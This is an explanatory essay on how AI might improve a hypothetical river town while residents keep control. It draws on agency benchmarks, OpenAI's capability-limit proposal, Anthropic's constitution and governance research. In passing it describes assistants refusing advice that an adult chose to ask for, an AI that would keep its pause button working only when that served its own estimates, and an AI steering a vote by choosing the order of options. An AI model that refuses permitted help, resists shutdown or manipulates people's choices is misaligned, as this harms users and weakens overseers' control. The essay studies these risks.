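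The objection is right about an ideal AI, but the reply is better advice for building a real one, because designers can check a separate penalty more easily than one value among many. Mitelut and colleagues go too far, however, when they conclude that as much live human feedback as possible should be removed from judgements about safety and that AI systems should evaluate their own effects on people. An AI that overruled residents to protect their agency would take away some of that agency.

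### Testing chatbots

Current chatbots don't calculate anyone's power, but researchers can test whether their answers tend to support it. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 AI models on six kinds of behaviour, using 500 messages from invented users for each kind. One AI model wrote the messages and another graded the replies, starting each at ten points and making deductions for particular faults. For example, a reply loses seven points if it simply gives the answer to a student who asked for help working something out.

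| Behaviour | Average score | Some higher and lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% | 62% to 81% for the newest models |
| Accepting a user's unusual values | 42% | Meta's models 56%, Anthropic's 25% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% | xAI's models 51% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% | Anthropic's models 60%, xAI's 18% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% | Claude Opus 4.1 62%, GPT-5 43% |
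| Keeping social boundaries | 33% | Claude 3.5 Haiku 94%, Claude Sonnet 4 13% |

The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all from 2025, so the scores may not describe today's assistants. The scores still show that support for agency doesn't reliably improve as models become more capable. For example, Anthropic's earlier models nearly always refused to act as a user's partner or personal adviser, while its later ones usually accepted.

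People can also disagree about whether all six behaviours support agency. In the tests of important decisions, a stressed user might ask the assistant to choose between two jobs and promise to follow its advice. An assistant that declines scores well, but it also refuses help that an adult chose to ask for. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the AI grader's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58, while individual raters' agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The raters evidently had quite different ideas of what a supportive reply looks like.

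The tests use single messages in English, so they can't show whether people who talk to an assistant for months gain or lose influence over their lives. Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to train models to maximize the scores. A model trained that way might ask a clarifying question about every request, even clear ones.

Developers can't simply rely on users' approval instead. Sharma and colleagues examined preference models, which developers use in training to predict which replies people will like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated several replies to each, and had a preference model pick the best. It sometimes picked a disempowering reply when a better one was available. Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference models should account for empowerment as well as immediate satisfaction. That would be useful, but developers would first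 have to settle some of the questions that divided the human raters.

### What AI companies have promised

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI stated its "core belief" that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and keep people in control of the future. The company had made similar commitments before. In April, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that AI would give people more capability and agency. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds that the company wants power spread widely and not concentrated in a few companies, governments or individuals.

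None of these statements defines empowerment in a way a machine could act on. OpenAI's wish to spread power widely resembles Heitzig and Potham's concern for the people with the fewest options, but OpenAI doesn't say how much it would reduce one person's power to increase another's. Empowering people can also conflict with keeping them in control of AI. A far more capable AI might give everyone better medicine, cheaper houses and more free time, while leaving them unable to understand or stop it.

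The November statement deals with this by proposing limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Before crossing each threshold, a company would have to show it had enough safeguards. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

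OpenAI wants limits even for an AI with good aims, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This matters to the dispute over handover, which has concentrated on whether people can trust an AI's aims. If OpenAI is right, confirming that an AI wants people to flourish would not be enough to keep them in charge.

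The proposal is much weaker on how the limits would work. Constantin notes that it doesn't set the first limit or specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Faisal adds that it doesn't mention a role for governments, although Anthropic's Amodei had published proposals for legislation hours earlier. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a company that couldn't monitor its models would have to stop under the proposed rule. But as long as companies judge their own monitoring, each can decide that its monitoring is good enough.

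Measurement is another difficulty. OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Faisal reports that OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains that models make by reasoning step by step before they answer. OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026) makes the more basic objection that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. A limit based on whether people can follow what a model is doing would partly avoid that objection, because it doesn't require a single scale for comparing minds.

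Anthropic takes a different approach in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, which describes how the company wants the model to think and behave. Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, rather than to maximize anyone's power, and to avoid encouraging kinds of dependence that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. It also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, and compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. If AI replaces those soldiers and officials, such refusals could preserve part of the check they provided, as long as the training works and Claude can recognize an illegitimate attempt to seize power.

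The constitution also gives human oversight priority over Claude's ethical judgement during the current period of AI development. Claude may object to being paused or retrained, but it shouldn't resist, even when it thinks people are making a mistake. Heitzig and Potham's AI would leave its pause button working only if that raised its estimate of human power. Anthropic's approach is safer when the AI's estimates are wrong. But the oversight is mainly Anthropic's, and the company can rewrite the constitution. The residents of a river town that relied on Claude would need some other way to hold it accountable.

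## Which arrangements let an AI improve conditions while people keep control?

A town can hold an AI accountable partly through how it divides decisions with the AI. Policies A and B don't specify details such as who sets a safety standard and who can undo a mistake. Four designs settle these details differently.

| Design | What the AI does in the river town | What residents decide |
|---|---|---|
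| Guaranteed floors | Keeps the water safe to drink and the streets safe from floods | Everything else |
| Fixed rules | Changes the conditions of life once, then stops | How to live under the new conditions |
| Drafted options | Draws up plans, forecasts their effects and carries out the one residents choose | Which plan to adopt, amend or undo |
| Many centres | Works for several separate bodies, each with its own instructions | What each body does, and which ones to join or leave |

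### Guaranteed floors

Residents list the harms that nobody should have to suffer and set a limit for each. The AI keeps the town within those limits as cheaply as it can, while an outside laboratory tests the water. Residents spend the rest of the budget as they like. This arrangement applies Nussbaum's thresholds to a town's budget. It suits the town's well because everyone wants clean water and anyone can have it tested.

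Setting the level is hard. South Africa's constitution gives everyone a right to sufficient water, and Johannesburg gave each household 6,000 litres a month free, enough for eight people to have 25 litres a day each. Five Soweto residents went to court to demand 50 litres a day per person. In *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009), the Constitutional Court ruled against them and declined to set an amount because it thought elected governments were better placed to do so. The city's allowance was also the same for every household, so sixteen people sharing a connection would get only 12.5 litres a day each.

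A flood standard has no natural level. If a levee has a 1% chance of being overtopped in any year, the chance that this happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. A levee built to a 0.1% standard reduces this to about 3%. If the town has $10 million a year to spend, and the two levees cost $2 million and $6 million a year, the higher standard halves what residents have left for everything else, from $8 million to $4 million. An AI that set the standard itself could decide how most of the town's money is spent just by being cautious. It should therefore show residents what each level costs and let them choose.

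Residents could reverse that choice later, but a majority living on high ground might vote to stop protecting the people by the river from floods. A national minimum standard of protection would prevent that. This design doesn't help the people who sleep above the market unless the town also limits noise, and a strict limit would settle the argument about the market without a vote. Each standard added in this way moves a decision from residents to whoever interprets the standards.

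### Fixed background rules

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested a different division, in which a powerful AI might give people a world that works on better rules and then leave them to use those rules. He compared this to legal precedent, which helps people plan their lives because they can predict what judges will do. The rules would also be like gravity, which people don't ask for exceptions because they know it doesn't adjust itself to individuals.

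Yudkowsky worries mainly about help that cuts the link between what people do and what happens to them. Suppose an AI wants a woman to have at least $1 million and will make up any shortfall in her earnings. It forecasts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. She would have had $1 million even if she had done nothing, although she earned nearly all of it. If the AI had instead given her $1 million outright and left her to earn anything more, she would have had both more help and more control. Every dollar she earned would have added to her total, whereas under the first policy her earnings add nothing until they pass $1 million.

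Yudkowsky thought the difference might depend on how the AI reached its decision, which would be hard to check. A commenter suggested a simpler test based only on what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less. Guaranteed minimums fail this test because the AI makes up any shortfall. That hardly matters for safe water, since few people want their access to it to depend on their own efforts, but it would matter if the AI guaranteed every stallholder a profit.

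In the river town, the AI might reshape the valley so that the river always spills into a low meadow when it rises above four metres. Residents could learn this rule in a minute and would know not to build in the meadow. A planner that decided case by case would have trouble keeping the meadow empty. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). If people expect the government to protect any houses built on a floodplain, they build there, and the government then has a good reason to protect the houses. An AI that cared about every household would face the same temptation unless it had no power to change the rule.

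Rules this simple may not exist for much of life. Another commenter on *Free to Optimize* argued that the improvements people want could be so complicated that only an intelligent being could enforce them. Yudkowsky replied that people find judges predictable because they can reason as judges do, but would find beings smarter than themselves harder to predict. His reply is a good reason to prefer simple rules, but it doesn't provide a simple rule for keeping a street lively while letting people sleep.

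The river may also change. If the climate gets wetter, the residents' grandchildren will inherit a four-metre rule that lets their streets flood. *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky's summary of his essays on what makes life worth living, relies on "a good initial choice of rules", but the people who live with a bad choice may have no way to correct it.

Yudkowsky had already recognized this danger in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The essay proposes an AI that works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The AI would then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky liked the idea of a small set of background rules that anyone could learn, but he left it out of the AI's starting design because he regarded such rules as guesses and thought they would be harder to remove than to add later.

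When people disagree, his proposal gives strong, settled wishes more weight than weak, confused ones, so 10% of people might outweigh 60%. In his original version, preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. In the town, people desperate for sleep might stop the market's expansion even if most residents mildly favoured it. The extrapolation would start from everyone alive, including infants. An infant's extrapolated wishes might not include growing into a human adult, but the majority's wishes could overrule them.

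But residents can't check the extrapolation. If they voted to keep the market and the AI moved it on the grounds that wiser versions of them would have agreed, they would have no way to show that the AI was wrong. Yudkowsky himself thinks that when one person helps another, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, though he thinks AI needs different precautions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends the method only to people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals. A river town could instead use the simpler standard Yudkowsky applies between people, and let residents reject a proposal after hearing the argument for it.

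### Options that residents can refuse and undo

Under the third design, residents say what they want to improve, and the AI drafts several plans with a forecast for each. Residents amend the plans and vote on them. The AI builds only the plan that wins, and residents try it for a set period before voting on whether to keep it.

AI systems can already do some of the drafting in urban planning. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial Planning of Urban Communities via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a planner that lays out land uses and roads one step at a time and learns from the score of the finished plan. The planner is designed to improve access to services and green space (*Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024) reports that this kind of planner beat human designs on objective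 measures, in both invented and real communities, and that designers who used one produced better plans in less time. But the people in Zheng and colleagues' tests were professional designers, so the results show that an AI can find a high-scoring plan, not whether residents would want to live in it.

*Intelli-Planner* (2026) adds a language model, which recommends a use for each plot based on the planning goals. The researchers tested it on parts of Beijing, Chicago and Madrid. They assigned each plot a random use, let the system replan the area, and compared the result with the area's actual layout. The score adds up all the measures with equal weight. As with the river town's market, different weights could favour a different plan, so residents would need to set the weights themselves or see how changing them affects the ranking.

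Some systems described as participatory don't involve residents. In *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (2023), software agents represent different groups and vote on how to use land. This may be an easy way to identify plans that would anger some people, but the agents can't withdraw consent on anyone's behalf.

*WeDesign* (Mushkani, Berard and Koseki, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop in Montreal where five groups of residents, architects, designers and AI specialists described public spaces and an image generator drew them. Participants found that seeing pictures immediately helped them talk and think of ideas. But the system had trouble showing what people with reduced mobility needed, drawing local architecture and handling requests in two languages. Residents whose needs don't appear in any picture may find it harder to get others to vote for designs that meet those needs. The study recorded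 what participants thought of the tool, and nobody built the spaces, so it can't show whether the designs would have worked.

A related project, *LIVS* (2025), worked with 30 community organizations in Montreal for two years and collected 37,710 comparisons between images of public spaces. People from different groups rated the same spaces differently on qualities such as safety and comfort, and a single average would have hidden that disagreement.

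AI may also help people who disagree find a shared position. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues asked small groups in Britain for their opinions on political questions. An AI drafted a statement for each group and revised it after members criticized it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators weren't professionals, and agreeing on a written statement is easier than agreeing on a change to a place, such as where to put a market.

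### A trial in Stockholm

Stockholm's congestion charge shows how a trial can work when people have a real chance to reverse it, though it did not involve AI. The city charged drivers to enter or leave its centre for seven months in 2006, stopped, and then held a referendum. *The Stockholm Congestion Charges* (Eliasson, 2014) reports that traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth. About a third of residents supported the charge just before it began, but 53% of the city's voters chose to keep it. Support later rose to about 70%.

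Most voters in the surrounding towns that held their own referendums voted against the charge, but the government brought it back anyway. Many of these voters drove into the city but had no vote in the city's decision. The river town would have the same problem with the villages downstream, since a levee that protects the town can send more water to them.

The rise in support is also hard to interpret, because people may have learned that the charge worked or may just have got used to it. The date of the second vote therefore affects the result. In the earlier toy model of the street, residents' tastes move only a third of the way towards the new street in two years but most of the way in ten, so the later the vote, the more it reflects tastes shaped by the new street. The town can't avoid this, but it can fix the date before the trial starts so that the AI can't choose one that favours its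 plan.

People also have to be able to afford to undo a plan. If the AI moves the market and sells the old pitches, a vote to return will have little effect. It could keep the pitches empty during the trial and set aside money for moving back, but some stallholders might have closed by then, and the money wouldn't bring back their regular customers. For changes like these, moving the market one day a week would be a safer trial than moving it completely.

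### Many centres and a right to leave

Residents who want different streets could also live in different places. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that no single kind of community would be best for everyone. His "framework for utopia" lets people found any community they like, as long as nobody has to join or stay. A community can have strict rules that a state couldn't justly impose on everybody, because its members have chosen them. People leave bad communities and copy good ones, so nobody has to design the best society in advance.

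An AI could make it much easier for people to choose where they live by building houses cheaply in both a lively town and a quiet one. But a right to leave protects people less the more they would lose by moving. If a family would lose the equivalent of $40,000 in money, customers and friendships, the town can make them worse off by up to that amount before leaving is worthwhile. The economist Albert Hirschman also pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, which removes the members who would have complained most effectively.

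Children have the weakest protection, because they don't choose their community and may not know about any other. Nozick admitted this difficulty and thought children should somehow learn what alternatives exist, although their community might want to keep that from them. An AI tutor could tell them, unless the community instructed it not to.

Neighbours who stay need a way to govern what they share. Elinor Ostrom, whose records from Nepal favoured canals that farmers ran themselves, compared many long-lasting fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). She found eight features that the successful ones tended to have:

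1. Clear limits on who may use the resource
2. Rules that suit local conditions
3. A say for most users in changing the rules
4. Monitors who are users or answer to them
5. Penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences
6. Cheap, local ways to settle disputes
7. Outside governments that let users organize
8. Smaller bodies nested within larger ones, where the resource is part of a larger system

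*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás, 2010) checked these features against 91 studies and found them well supported. Most of the evidence comes from case studies, and none of it involved an AI. But Ostrom's communities ranged from about 50 to 15,000 people, which includes the size of a river town of 8,000.

Her fourth feature would be especially useful. An AI could watch the river gauges and record who dumps waste upstream, but it should report to the people who use the river, and they should be able to replace it. The eighth would let the street's residents and traders govern the market while a river district that included the downstream villages governed the levee, giving the villages a say that the Stockholm commuters lacked.

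*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI systems themselves. It proposes that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that people should decide what flourishing means. A community would write its own norms into a module that adjusts a general AI model, and members who disagreed could leave with a modified copy. Competing organizations would sell such modules, independent auditors would test whether an AI upheld its intended values, and many bodies would share oversight.

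The group, which includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, overstates its case when it argues that any central attempt to define the good life "inevitably collapses into paternalism or authoritarianism". Governments set central standards for drinking water, which is part of a good life, without becoming authoritarian. The argument is more convincing for the market street, where knowledge is local and people reasonably want different things.

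Customization works best for choices that people can make separately. Two neighbours can get marriage advice from differently adjusted AIs, but they have to share one street. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest new kinds of arbitration for conflicts between AI agents with different values, though few have been tried at scale. Sharing authority can also slow a town's decisions. If five bodies must approve a project, and each independently approves a good one 80% of the time, only 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of good projects go ahead. The same rule makes a bad project just as hard to reverse, unless each body can stop its own part.

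### Who writes the menu?

In all four designs, somebody shapes the town before residents choose, by listing the floors, writing the rules, drafting the plans or drawing the boundaries between bodies. If the AI does this, residents may still vote, but only on options it has chosen.

This can happen even if the AI presents every option honestly. Suppose three equally large groups rank three plans for the market:

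| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sleep above it | Move to the hall | Shorter hours | No change |
| Shoppers | Shorter hours | No change | Move to the hall |
| Stallholders | No change | Move to the hall | Shorter hours |

The hall beats shorter hours, shorter hours beats no change, and no change beats the hall, each by two groups to one. If the town votes on two plans at a time, whoever sets the order can get any of the three results. To move the market, the AI first asks residents to choose between shorter hours and no change. Shorter hours wins, and then loses to the hall. To keep the market as it is, the AI starts with the hall against shorter hours. The hall wins, and then loses to no change.

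A town can guard against this by letting residents add plans and by randomizing the order of votes. It can also ask several AI systems from different companies for drafts, although the systems may share blind spots. These measures work less well if one AI is much more persuasive than everyone else, because it can influence residents by choosing which forecasts to show them.

Defenders of these designs can also answer that some influence is unavoidable. Yudkowsky says of his own proposal that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." If the AI drafted nothing, the residents with the most free time and the best connections would write the plans, much as influential families probably chose the sites of some wells in Bangladesh. This is a good reply to anyone who wants no influence at all, but it doesn't excuse every kind of influence. People can fairly ask for a menu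 of options that they can change.

Yudkowsky also judges whether a procedure is fair by asking what advice he would give to people with terrible values who were building a powerful AI and sincerely wanted to avoid a mistake, then trying to follow that advice himself. The residents who want quiet could ask what rules they would accept if the stallholders controlled the AI. They would probably want the right to propose plans, see the forecasts behind them and vote again later, so they should offer the stallholders the same rights.

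Those rights do little for residents who have no ideas of their own. In *Principles for a New Utopianism*, Cave (2026) argues that people must both avert disaster and decide which transformations they want from artificial general intelligence. Cave, a Cambridge academic writing for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, proposes a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope" that learns from twentieth-century turmoil. In the river town, residents might follow this advice by describing the streets they want before they see the AI's drafts.

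A more cautious essay from Forethought contrasts utopianism, which tries to work out an ideal end state, with aiming for "viatopia". Viatopia could, for example, be a stable society, safe from catastrophe, in which people still debate what a good life is. The two approaches are compatible if people treat their visions as things to try, but not if anyone uses the AI to make one vision permanent.

Children can't vote on any of this, and asking today's residents to approve the distant future for them would not solve the problem. Yudkowsky points out that many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson argued that no generation could bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that laws should expire after 19 years. The river town could likewise have the AI's authority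 expire unless each generation renewed it. But the levee would still need maintenance after that authority expired. Unless the town had trained people to do the work or could hire another system, the next generation would face floods if it dismissed the AI.
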